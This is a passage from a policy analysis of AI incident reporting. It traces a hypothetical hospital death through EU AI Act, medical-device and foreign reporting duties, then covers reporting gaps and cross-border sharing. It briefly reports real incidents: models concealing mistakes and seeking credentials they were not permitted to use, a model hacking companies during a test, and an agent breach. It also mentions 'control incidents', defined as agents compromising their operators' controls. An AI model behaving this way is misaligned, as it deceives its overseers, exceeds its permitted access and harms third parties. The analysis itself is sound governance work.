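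Those people suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would not depend on whether OpenAI had to report the breach or how quickly it did so. But it would still have to overcome the exemption for research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. It might also leave the meaning of "serious incident" unresolved.

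### What disclosure added, and what companies decided for themselves

After the Hugging Face breach, voluntary disclosure gave the public much more information than any reporting law would have. Reports to the AI Office and to Californian authorities are not public, but OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts. OpenAI also gave outside investigators access and told a software supplier about flaws its models had found. Other developers and potential victims could use this information without waiting for an authority to pass it on.

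The misalignment framework also covers events far below the legal thresholds. OpenAI disclosed six incidents under it, including some in which models concealed mistakes or looked for credentials they had no permission to use. Regulators and researchers would probably not have heard of these otherwise. But OpenAI published the earliest incident, from October 2025, almost a year after it happened.

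Companies also decided whom to tell and how. OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government about the breach of its health portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

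Outside investigations also depended on the company's cooperation, and another developer might not allow one. GovAI says the investigations that followed the recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

OpenAI's new framework gives the company the most discretion when an incident involves third parties. Fried and Sabin report that the track without a fixed deadline will generally apply to complex cases of this kind. These cases take longer to investigate, and publishing details too early could expose a victim to further attacks. But the third party may be a foreign hospital or government that needs a warning quickly. The framework allows OpenAI to issue an initial notice before its investigation is complete, but does not require it to.

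## How knowledge of the harm reaches the company that must report

Most reporting periods start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never learns of one rarely has a deadline. In the hospital case, news of the harm has to get from a ward in Germany to India and then to California. Suppose the patient dies in March 2028 and the software is new enough for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to cover it.

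### From the ward to the developer

The patient's family knows that she waited too long and died, but may not know that software decided her place in the queue. Deployers must tell people when an AI system helps make decisions about them, according to the summary in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 26*. However, the family would not learn from a notice in the waiting room that her ranking was wrong. If they blame a shortage of nurses, they will complain about that instead of the software. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect harm with diffuse effects. Its discovery then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, which range from bug reports to stories in the press.

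The hospital is the first organisation that can connect the death with the ranking, because it has the patient's record and the staff who saw the screen. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* notes. If the software runs on the Indian company's servers, most of the logs are there, and Article 19 puts a similar duty on that company. If the death leads to a dispute and a lawyer first writes to the hospital in the eighth month, the hospital and the company may both have lawfully deleted their logs.

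The hospital must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, but it may also have to report a risk before any such incident occurs. Under Article 26(5), which activeMind.legal reproduces, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. Repeated wrong rankings could therefore require a notice even if nurses corrected them in time. But the duty to stop using the system gives a busy emergency department a reason not to investigate these errors, because admitting the risk means going back to ranking patients by hand.

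The Indian company can compare the hospital's complaint with those from other customers. It has logs from its own software and perhaps a record of what it sent to the model, but it learns the outcome only if someone tells it. A support ticket about an odd ranking may go into the same queue as password resets.

Even once the Indian company understands what happened, the AI Act does not appear to require it to tell the Californian company. Article 26 requires deployers to notify the provider of the system, and Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help that provider. Under the Code of Practice, developers should make reporting easy for adapters, but adapters have no duty to report. The Californian company, which must report incidents with its model, therefore depends on a contract or goodwill to learn of them. The Indian company may prefer to stay silent if it suspects its own code is at fault.

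The Californian company sees at most the text that arrives and leaves. A summary of symptoms that omits a head injury looks like any other summary, and the company cannot tell from the text that the patient later died. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. A hospital may well insist that the developer delete patients' text at once, in which case the developer would hear of the death after its own evidence had been deleted.

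### What companies must tell each other

Four articles of the Act help information move along the supply chain. The dates below are for Annex III systems, such as the ranking software. For AI in regulated products, the first three articles apply from 2 August 2028.

| Article | What one company owes another | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 25(2) | The first provider gives a new provider documentation, known failure modes and technical access | 2 December 2027 |
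| 25(4) | A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system agree in writing on information, access and help | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer keeps logs and tells the provider about risks and serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| 53 | The developer of a general-purpose model informs companies that build on it | 2 August 2025 |

Article 25(2) applies when a company becomes the provider of a system that someone else built, for example by modifying it. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council specified that the first provider must then give the new one technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for purposes such as testing. A hospital that had modified its copy could use this obligation to find out whether the Indian company already knew that the software misjudged unconscious patients.

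Article 25(2) requires the Indian company to help the hospital, but does not require the hospital to tell the company what its investigation finds, even if 49 other hospitals use the same code. A first provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use does not have to help, so a company that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool against the chatbot provider's terms would have to discover the failure modes itself.

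Article 25(4) covers the hospital case even if nobody has modified anything, because the Californian company supplies a model for a high-risk system. The written agreement must enable the Indian company "to fully comply" with the Act. That should include reporting and investigating incidents, although the article does not mention them. An agreement that offered only help with installation would not be enough.

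The July 2026 amendments also added Articles 25(2) and 25(4) to the provisions that carry fines at the €15 million or 3% level. Oddly, that list now covers a missing supply agreement but not a missing incident report under Article 73. The new entry applies to "providers and operators", which should include the Californian company, as the provider of a model, but a firm that supplied only labelled data might be neither.

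Article 53 is the only one of the four that already applies, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do and to comply with the Act. This information describes the model in general, so it may include a warning that summaries sometimes omit details but will not identify a particular summary that did.

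The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign it to publish contact details for requests. If an adapter needs further information to comply with the Act, these companies must provide it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, though they may protect trade secrets. They also keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model's release. An investigator could use these versions to check what the developer had disclosed by the day of the death, but the commitment doesn't cover the old model itself.

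### How slow notices use up ten days

Suppose the hospital bought the software from a German distributor that left the Indian company's name on it. Staff habitually take problems to the distributor's help desk. The Californian company has signed the Code.

| Date in 2028 | Event | Days since the hospital knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The hospital realises that a wrong ranking contributed to the death | 0 |
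| 4 March | The hospital tells the distributor | 3 |
| 8 March | The distributor tells the Indian company | 7 |
| 10 March | The Indian company rules out its own code and questions the Californian company | 9 |
| 24 March | The Californian company answers, on the last day the Code allows | 23 |

If the ten-day limit for deaths starts when the hospital becomes aware of the incident, the report is due on 11 March, and seven of the ten days pass before the Indian company hears anything. If it starts when the Indian company becomes aware, the more likely reading, the report is due on 18 March. Even then, the answer from California arrives six days late, so the Indian company has to file an incomplete report. The hospital and the distributor have probably broken the law, since the Act requires both to pass such news on immediately, but penalising them later would not restore the time the Indian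 company lost.

If the Indian company mentions the death in its question of 10 March, the Californian company has reason to suspect that its model contributed, and its own ten days to report under the Code's safety chapter arguably begin. Its first report would then be due on 20 March, four days before it has to answer the Indian company. If the Indian company asks only how often the model overlooks head injuries, the Californian company learns of no incident and has nothing to report.

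If each notice instead takes one day and the developer answers in two, the Indian company learns of the harm on 3 March, asks its question on 5 March and has the answer on 7 March, four days before the stricter deadline.

### What an incident clause contains

A supply contract can set that faster timetable in a page or less. The table shows terms that would work in the hospital case.

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it prevents |
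|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Any death or serious injury to which the software or model may have contributed, and repeated errors that staff caught in time | A company waits for proof before telling anyone |
| Notice period | 24 hours from first suspicion, to an address that someone reads at weekends | The message waits at a help desk |
| Evidence | Both companies keep the logs, settings and versions in use that day until the authority closes the case | Routine deletion or an update removes the cause |
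| Who files | The Indian company reports on the system and the Californian company on the model, and each sends the other a copy | Each assumes that the other has reported |
| Foreign authorities | Either company may give relevant information to a competent authority in any country, without unnecessary personal data | A confidentiality clause delays the report |

The first contract term applies on suspicion alone because proof often requires evidence that only the other company has. The evidence term covers the provider's suppliers, who are not bound by the Act's limits on altering evidence. The filing term helps the companies plan, but it cannot release either of them from a legal duty.

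Every contract in the chain needs matching terms, because a 24-hour promise from the Californian company does little good if the distributor can take a week. A small adapter usually buys access to a model on the developer's standard terms and cannot negotiate an incident clause. From December 2027, Article 25(4) and the fine attached to it will give adapters an argument for better terms. GovAI proposes that the law specify what data frontier developers must preserve, so that adapters would not have to bargain for it.

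### Open-weight models and resold access

If the hospital builds its own tool on an open-weight model, the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. Read literally, the article requires the developer to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on its model, even those it doesn't know about. The licence might count as that agreement if it listed the information and help the developer offers, but a licence that only disclaimed all responsibility would be much less likely to count.

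The same developer has lighter duties under Article 53 of the Act, because the duty to inform those who adapt a model does not cover qualifying open-source models without systemic risk. The developer could therefore be exempt from the general duty to document its model and still have to help each provider of a high-risk system. Legislators may not have noticed this mismatch.

Open weights have one advantage for an investigation. The hospital has the exact model that produced the ranking, which nobody can replace remotely, so it can rerun the patient's case if it kept the inputs and settings. But it may have nobody to ask about the cause, and the developer will hear of the death only if the hospital volunteers the news or a journalist reports it. The developer could include an address for incident reports in the model's documentation at almost no cost.

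If the Indian company buys access from a reseller, meaning a company that sells access to models it did not train, the developer's records may show only the reseller's account. The agreement under Article 25(4) would presumably be with the reseller, which cannot promise logs that it does not hold. The reseller would need matching incident clauses with the developer and the Indian company. The Indian company could also write directly to the contact address that signatories of the Code must publish, since the Code does not limit such requests to direct customers.

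### Agents without a known operator

The usual chain of notices fails completely when an AI agent harms someone who has no connection with its operator, as in the Hugging Face breach. The victim sees network addresses and perhaps stolen passwords, but no company name.

The victim can identify the operator if the agent carries a reliable identifier, or if a developer matches the victim's records against its logs. Matching records could fail when an open-weight model runs on rented servers, because the developer has no logs and the hosting company may be the only one that knows who the customer is. Sidhu and colleagues add that the memory systems of current agents may not record enough for an investigation.

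GovAI recommends that the law require more reliable attribution of agents. That would help with companies whose agents misbehave by accident, but less with criminals, who would remove their agents' identifiers. Evidence can also disappear when a victim shuts an agent out in a hurry. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping AI systems, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve.

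### Secrecy and data-transfer rules

Companies that know whom to contact may still hesitate to send their evidence. The hospital's evidence includes health data, and EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU. The first notice can usually omit personal data, because the Indian company needs the time, the software version, the ranking and the reason it was wrong, but not the patient's name. Finding the cause may require the full text that the model received, so the companies should arrange the legal safeguards for that transfer before an incident occurs.

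Rules in the supplier's country can block information going the other way. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the adapter were a Chinese company, it might fear that a German market surveillance authority counted as such a body, and could spend the ten days waiting for approval.

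Trade secrets are easier to handle, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential information. A developer can give an authority information that it would not give a customer. If the Californian company refused to answer the Indian company, the German authority could ask the AI Office to obtain the documentation. The Code allows this when the authority strictly needs the information to supervise a high-risk system that another company built on the model.

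### The dispute over wider notice duties

Legislators could close the largest gap in the chain by requiring adapters to tell developers about harm and developers to warn their other customers. Companies reasonably object that a small adapter would need staff to assess every complaint. A notice could also reveal the adapter's customers and its product's weaknesses to a developer that may sell a competing product.

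Noise is the most serious of these concerns. If a developer had 10,000 adapters and each sent one false alarm a month, the developer would receive more than 300 a day. Sidhu and colleagues describe how high volumes of automated alerts already burden the people who check them. The European Commission reads "serious incident" narrowly for a similar reason.

The Commission's narrow reading protects authorities, though, and a developer is better placed than they are to sort technical complaints about its own model. The developer also benefits from these complaints. Wei and Heim list several uses for incident information, including preventing a recurrence, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. A notice that gives the output, the model version and the harm is enough to start with, and it doesn't have to contain the adapter's code or its customers' names.

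A narrow duty would meet most of the objections. It would require notice within a day for a suspected death or serious injury, and a monthly summary for near misses. It would also fit the industry's own aim, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as timely notice of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Even so, a company that fears a lawsuit will be tempted to decide that it has no suspicions to report. GovAI proposes pilot schemes that would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Adapters and hospitals would need similar protection, because news of the harm has to pass through them before it reaches the developer.

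## One harm followed through every regime

At 09:00 on Monday 4 September 2028, the German hospital concludes that a wrong ranking contributed to its patient's death. By then the AI Act's high-risk rules apply both to the uses in Annex III and to AI in regulated products. The Indian company launched the software in late August 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not cover it. The ranking was wrong because the Californian company's model left a head injury out of its summary of the patient's symptoms. The model carries systemic risk, and its developer has signed the Code of Practice.

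The hospital tells the Indian company on Tuesday 5 September. On Friday 8 September the Indian company traces the error to the model and tells the Californian company.

### Why device law governs the main report

The software predicts from each patient's symptoms how long she can safely wait. That prediction is a prognosis, and staff use it to decide whom to treat first, so the software is a medical device under EU law. A program that sorted the queue only by arrival time and free beds probably would not be a medical device, even though a patient could also die waiting in that queue.

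Sorting emergency patients is also an Annex III use, so the software is on both of the AI Act's lists. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council decided that the provider of a system on both lists follows the product law's assessment procedure. The Indian company still reports the death under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, not Article 73 of the AI Act, because Article 73(10) applies to any high-risk system that is a device.

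| Latest date in 2028 | Who reports to whom | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September, without delay | Hospital to the federal device authority | German ordinance on device incidents |
| 5 September, 09:00 | Hospital to the Indian company, any importer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26(5), with the 24 hours from the Commission's draft |
| 15 September | Indian company to the federal device authority | Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 |
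| 18 September | Californian company to the AI Office | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the ten days from the Code |
| 5 October | Indian company to the FDA, if it sells the same or similar software in the United States | Part 803 of the US device rules |
| 16 October | Californian company's first update to the AI Office, if it reported on the last day | Code of Practice |

These are outer limits, and the Indian company should report as soon as it suspects its software played a part, which could well be the day the hospital calls.

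Two duties under the AI Act remain. The hospital must send its notice under Article 26(5), and the Californian company must report on its model. The Indian company would have to report under Article 73 only if the death were part of a breach of fundamental rights.

If the software is a device, the market surveillance authority's seven-day deadline also does not apply, because that deadline starts only when a provider reports under Article 73. Any withdrawal of the software then depends on the procedures in device law.

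If the software were not a device, the Indian company would report the death to the market surveillance authority under Article 73(4). The report would be due on 15 September, or on 14 September if the deadline runs from when the hospital became aware. If the company reported on 15 September, the authority would have to act by 22 September.

A pending revision of medical device law could change the result before September 2028. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), the Commission's December 2025 proposal may exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The July 2026 amendments left AI devices in the high-risk class, and Taylor Wessing, in *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, expected lawmakers to decide how the two laws fit together mainly through the revision. The Parliament's public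 health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them.

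The revision would affect incident reports less than assessments, because device law already governs the main report. The hospital's notice under Article 26(5) might disappear, though the software would still be on the Annex III list. The Californian company would still have to report, since Article 55 concerns the model and not the device.

### California and India

California would require no report, because the model is too small for SB 53 and the death is not a critical safety incident. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied has a trigger like SB 53's, which is catastrophic risk from a model above a compute threshold.

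India's AI rules would not require a report either, because the six-hour duty covers only cyber incidents. The Indian company would still have to check whether India's ordinary device law covers a death abroad.

### The same death in December 2026

Now suppose the hospital reaches the same conclusion on Monday 7 December 2026, about an earlier version of the software. On the better reading of the amended Act, the duties of providers and deployers under Articles 73 and 26 have not yet begun. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the Act the same way.

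| Report on the death | Device, 2028 | Not a device, 2028 | Device, 2026 | Not a device, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital to the device authority | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital to the Indian company and the market surveillance authority | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indian company to the device authority | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Indian company to the market surveillance authority | No | Yes | No | No |
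| Californian company to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the AI system is a medical device, only the hospital's notice under the AI Act no longer applies. The Indian company should still hear of the death, because Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires the device authority to make sure manufacturers learn of hospitals' reports.

If the software is not a device, the only report left is the Californian company's. Nobody has to tell that company about the death, so in practice there may be no report.

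### A different product or event

The remaining cases are again set in September 2028 and change one fact at a time. First, suppose the Indian company's software scores loan applicants for a German bank. It misreads one woman's income, and the bank refuses her a loan she could have afforded. Nobody has to report this, because a mistake about income is not in itself a breach of fundamental rights, and one refusal does not meet the large-scale test in the European Commission's draft guidance. The bank's systems are running normally, so DORA does not apply either.

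The result is different if the software rejects applicants because they live in mostly minority neighbourhoods. If the bank discovers the pattern on 4 September and tells the Indian company the next day, the company's report is due by 20 September. If the same pattern is occurring in three member states, it may be a widespread infringement, and the report would then be due by 7 September. The report would go to the financial supervisor, which under Article 74(6) normally acts as the market surveillance authority for AI that banks use in their financial services. The bank would also have to notify the supervisor. The Californian company would have to report to the AI Office if its model contributed.

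The next version of the hospital case includes a personal-data breach. An attacker gets in through the software's connection to the hospital's network, copies 2,000 patients' records and alters others. The software then ranks the patient last because her record no longer mentions the head injury. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives a similar example without a death, in which a healthcare agent exposes patient data.

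If the hospital discovers the breach at 09:00 on 4 September and NIS2 applies, it must send an early warning to the CSIRT or another competent authority by 09:00 on 5 September. By 09:00 on 7 September it must send that body a fuller notification and report the breach to the data protection authority under the GDPR. Including those it must tell about the death, the hospital has to contact four authorities within 72 hours, while its staff are also trying to stop the attack and look after patients.

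Because of the attack, each company could also argue that it need not report the death, since its technology worked correctly on false data. The Indian company's argument is weak, because device law requires a report if a causal link is reasonably possible, and software that accepts altered records without a warning may have performed badly. The Californian company has a better case if its model summarised the altered record accurately.

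The software's status as a device also exempts the Indian company from the Cyber Resilience Act. If the software were not a device and ran on the hospital's own computers, the company might also have to warn a CSIRT within 24 hours.

All these periods run from awareness, so an authority may ask the hospital to prove what it knew and when. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record of what AI agents and people did, which could show when an organisation detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage. The record would not settle whether an incident is reportable or who is responsible for it.

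### Different companies in the chain

Suppose a German reseller puts its own name on the Indian company's software and changes nothing else. The reseller becomes the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer under device law, so it must report the death by 15 September. It will probably need the Indian company's help to explain the fault.

The AI Act lets the reseller and the Indian company agree that the Indian company keeps the provider's obligations, but under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, such an agreement works only if the label identifies the original manufacturer. If the label names only the reseller, the reseller has to report the death, while the Indian company might have to report a breach of fundamental rights by the same software. A hospital could not tell from the product that the duties were split this way.

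Even if the Californian company builds and sells the ranking software itself, it reports the death to the German device authority, because Article 75(1) leaves AI in Annex I products, including medical devices, to national authorities. It reports only its model's part in the death to the AI Office. If it suspects the model as soon as the hospital calls on 5 September, both reports are due by 15 September.

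The AI Office receives the system report only if the software is not a device. In that case, the same company sends it two reports on the same death, one under Article 75(1a) and one under Article 55. The German authority still depends on the hospital's notice.

In another version, the Indian company uses an open-weight model from a Chinese developer that has not signed the Code. The reports from the hospital and the Indian company stay the same. If the model carries systemic risk, the Chinese developer must report to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no limit in days, but it may not know that the Indian company uses its model. If the model carries no systemic risk, nobody has to report on the model.

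The hospital might also build its own software on the Chinese model. Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation covers devices on the EU market, which probably excludes a tool that never leaves the hospital. Article 73(10) of the AI Act still exempts the provider from reporting the death, because the tool is a device. The hospital would then only have to give notice as a deployer, on a literal reading of Article 26(5), and file a report under the German ordinance. In a member state without such an ordinance, the law might require only the notice.

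### Other countries and smaller harms

Suppose a German company adapts the Californian model and sells the finished device in Germany and Kenya, and the patient dies in Nairobi. As with a death in Brazil, neither Article 73 nor device law names an authority to receive a report of the death. The German company might still have to inform a European authority if it withdrew the software in Kenya or concluded that the software presented a risk.

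Schwab and colleagues found no binding rule in force in Kenya that requires AI providers to report serious incidents, though Kenyan law on medical products could still require a report. Article 55 of the AI Act, read literally, would require the Californian company to report to the AI Office, but the Act does not require the Kenyan hospital to tell anyone about the death. If the German company also sold the software in the United States, the FDA would expect it to report the death. The FDA could then learn of a fault in a German product before any German authority did.

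Finally, suppose that nobody dies. A fault makes 400 patients in Germany, Austria, France and Poland wait forty minutes longer than they should, and all of them recover normally. The European Commission's draft would treat a longer hospital stay caused by the delay as serious harm to health, but no patient needs one, so no single case is a serious incident.

A footnote in the draft says that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the harm's scale and scope. An authority could use this to argue that the 400 delays together are serious. The argument has limits, because the footnote concerns how to judge serious harm to "a person's health", and here no one person's health has suffered much.

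Device law handles the delays better, because its rule on trends, Article 88, could require the Indian company to report them. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for a product that is not a device.

### The reports that each case produces

The table covers reports to authorities in September 2028 and assumes that each company learns what it needs to know. The software is a device except where noted.

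| Case | Reports owed | Duplicates | What nobody must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Hospital to the device and market surveillance authorities; Indian company to the device authority; Californian company to the AI Office | Three organisations on one death | – |
| One mistaken loan refusal | None | None | The refusal |
| Loans refused by neighbourhood | Bank and Indian company to the financial supervisor; Californian company to the AI Office | Three organisations on one pattern | – |
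| Data breach and death | As in the original case, plus hospital to the CSIRT and the data protection authority | Hospital tells four authorities | – |
| Reseller's name on the software | As in the original case, with the reseller in the Indian company's place | Three organisations on one death | – |
| Californian company sells the device | Hospital as in the original case; Californian company to the device authority and the AI Office | One company tells two authorities | – |
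| Californian company sells software that is not a device | Hospital to the market surveillance authority; Californian company twice to the AI Office | One company tells one authority twice | – |
| Open-weight Chinese model | As in the original case, with the Chinese developer in the Californian company's place if its model carries systemic risk | Up to three organisations on one death | The model's part, if it does not carry systemic risk |
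| Death in Kenya | Californian company to the AI Office, on a literal reading | None | The device's part, under EU incident rules |
| 400 short delays | Indian company to device authorities, if the trend is significant | None | All the delays, if the software is not a device |

### Two kinds of duplication

The most common kind of duplication is several organisations reporting the same event, as in the original case. This helps authorities because each organisation knows different facts. The hospital knows how long the patient waited, the Indian company knows how its software ranked her, and the Californian company knows what its model left out. Authorities may also still learn of the event if one organisation fails to report it.

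It is hard to tell that the reports concern the same death. The Indian company's report names a medical device, while the Californian company's names a model and leaves out protected personal data. The Code does not require a report to refer to reports made under other laws. The market surveillance authority must notify the Commission under Article 73(11), so the AI Office could also hear of the death that way and might count it twice.

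The second kind is one organisation sending the same facts to several authorities, as the hospital does after the data breach. The CSIRT can help stop the attack, the data protection authority looks after the people whose records the attacker copied, and the device authority can act against the software. But all three need much the same account of events, so most of the extra work is filling in different forms by different deadlines.

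In a variant of this duplication, the Californian company sells software that is not a device and sends two reports to the AI Office. This duplication is the hardest to justify, because the office could get everything it needs from one document.

### Five kinds of gap

When the Indian company builds on a Chinese model without systemic risk, it reports the death as an incident involving its own product. No company has to report faults in the model itself, such as its omission of head injuries, even if dozens of other medical products depend on it.

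The mistaken loan refusal has a possible duty-holder and an authority to receive a report, but nothing triggers the duty to report it. This gap is probably wider outside the EU. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), other jurisdictions mostly deal with AI failures under cybersecurity or product liability law, which may miss bias. A bank there might not have to report anything even if its software rejected every applicant from a neighbourhood.

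In the Kenyan case, there is no authority for the German company to report to. The company is subject to EU law and would have to report the same death within ten days if it had happened in Germany. But the place of the harm determines which authority receives the report, and no European authority is responsible for Nairobi.

A company with a duty to report an incident may fail to do so because it is unaware of the harm. The Chinese developer of a systemic-risk model has a duty, a trigger and an addressee, but it may never hear of the death. The same could happen to the Californian company in December 2026. This is probably the most common of the five gaps, because every report in the table depends on someone noticing the harm and passing the news on.

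The 400 delays are hard to notice because nobody combines the hospitals' figures. If the cases are evenly spread, each hospital sees at most about a hundred late patients and may blame a busy month. Only the Indian company could compare all four countries, but the AI Act requires hospitals to tell it about harm that is not serious only if they have reason to think the software presents a risk. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem how different organisations should share monitoring when the signs of an incident are so scattered. They also cite an argument for reporting every incident, however small, because harms that look insignificant alone can be severe in total. That would reveal the delays, but authorities would have to sort them from thousands of reports about faults that hurt no one.

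## How authorities share reports, and proposals to improve it

In the hospital case of September 2028, three European authorities receive different reports on the same death, and the FDA may receive another. An official needs all of these reports to learn why the patient died and whether the same fault threatens patients elsewhere. EU law provides for some sharing among European authorities, but there are far fewer arrangements for sharing between the EU and other countries.

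### Inside the EU

Under Article 73(11) of the AI Act, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They follow the procedure in Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law, which uses Safety Gate, a rapid alert system for dangerous products. The Commission checks the alerts and passes them to the other member states, so the French authorities should hear of the German death.

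Safety Gate is better suited to reporting unsafe toys than unexplained deaths. An alert normally describes a product, its risk and the measure an authority has taken, such as a recall, but a few days after the patient dies, the German authority may have only the hospital's suspicion. An alert must also describe the product's supply chain, which for most products means manufacturers, importers and distributors. Unless someone thinks to name the Californian model as well, authorities that supervise other products built on it may miss the connection.

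Authorities also record their investigations and measures in ICSMS, a database that market surveillance officials across the EU can search. Both systems publish information about dangerous products, but only authorities can see confidential business information.

The AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, advises on how to apply the Act. It can discuss findings from serious incident reports, but it cannot investigate a death or order a recall. If a high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more member states, national authorities and the Commission can propose a joint investigation. Device law, by contrast, requires device authorities to coordinate their assessments when there is concern about similar serious incidents with the same device in several member states.

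The AI Act does not require anyone to match the Californian company's report with the Indian company's. The AI Office must forward certain reports on systems to one national authority, but Article 55 has no forwarding rule for reports on models. A shared reference number would solve much of this problem with little effort. The hospital could create one on the first day and pass it up the chain, and each company could include it in its reports.

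### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point that would let an organisation file one report on a platform run by ENISA, which would send it to each authority that needs it. The proposal covers reports under the GDPR, NIS2, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the EU's rules on electronic identification, but not the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council dealt with the AI Act through a separate proposal, whose main changes did not include an entry point for incident reports.

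The platform is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The same package would also change the GDPR and the rules on online tracking. Some people fear that these changes will weaken privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Disputes over them could delay the platform.

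If the hospital case also involves a data breach, the hospital has to contact four authorities within 72 hours. The platform would let it reach the cybersecurity and data protection authorities with one form, but the hospital would still have to write separately to the device and market surveillance authorities. Extending the platform to the AI Act would help officials see that several reports concern the same death. The main objection is security, since one platform would hold details of unrepaired weaknesses in hospitals, banks and power networks.

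### Between countries

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Countries can use this template to compare their records, but they need another way to exchange them. The European Commission has said it wants reporting under Article 73 to align with the framework.

The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, so it contains only public information. The incidents it recorded rose almost 50% over six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Greater press coverage may explain part of that rise. A death that the hospital reported confidentially and no journalist wrote about would not appear in the monitor.

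An international network of government AI institutes, which began work in November 2024, includes the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Its members mainly compare methods for testing models and run joint tests. Most of the institutes are not regulators and have no mandatory incident reports to share. Britain and the United States also agreed in 2024 that their institutes would exchange information about models' capabilities and risks. The institutes could share confidential findings under that agreement, but it does not oblige either country to pass on a report of a particular death.

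Article 78 of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that protects it adequately. Germany could therefore send the Indian company's report to an Indian regulator once such an arrangement existed.

The United States is building its own channels. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents, along with channels for reporting these incidents to the agencies. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take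 and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

Ranking a patient wrongly would not be a control incident, because the software was doing the task it was given. State law adds more recipients for reports. Fischer and Presta write that, starting in early 2027, Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, using essentially the same definition as California and New York.

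| Arrangement | What it moves | Does it carry confidential reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73(11) | Notices of serious incidents, from national authorities to the Commission | Yes, among EU authorities |
| ICSMS | Records of investigations and measures | Yes, among EU authorities |
| AI Board | Advice and experience | Not routinely |
| Single entry point (proposed) | Cybersecurity and data incident reports | Yes, but not AI Act reports |
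| OECD reporting framework | Nothing; it is a common template | No |
| OECD incident monitor | Summaries of news reports | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing methods and results | Not incident reports as such |
| US federal channels | Developers' reports on control incidents and near misses | Yes, to US agencies |

### Which incidents need an international response

Even with better channels, authorities would have to decide which reports to send abroad. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria, which an official would apply in order:

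1. AI was a causal factor.
2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. The incident belongs to a short list that always requires escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case officials assess them together.
5. Harm of a recognised kind has occurred and is severe or catastrophic.
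6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a failure affecting other systems or countries.

The result is "escalate" (coordinate internationally), "alert" (share information or offer help) or "discard". The German patient's death would probably lead to an alert, because hospitals in other countries may use products built on the same model. If the same omission killed patients in several countries, the deaths would count together under the fourth criterion, which would make escalation more likely.

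The researchers walked ten cases through the criteria and varied the facts to see when the result changed.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
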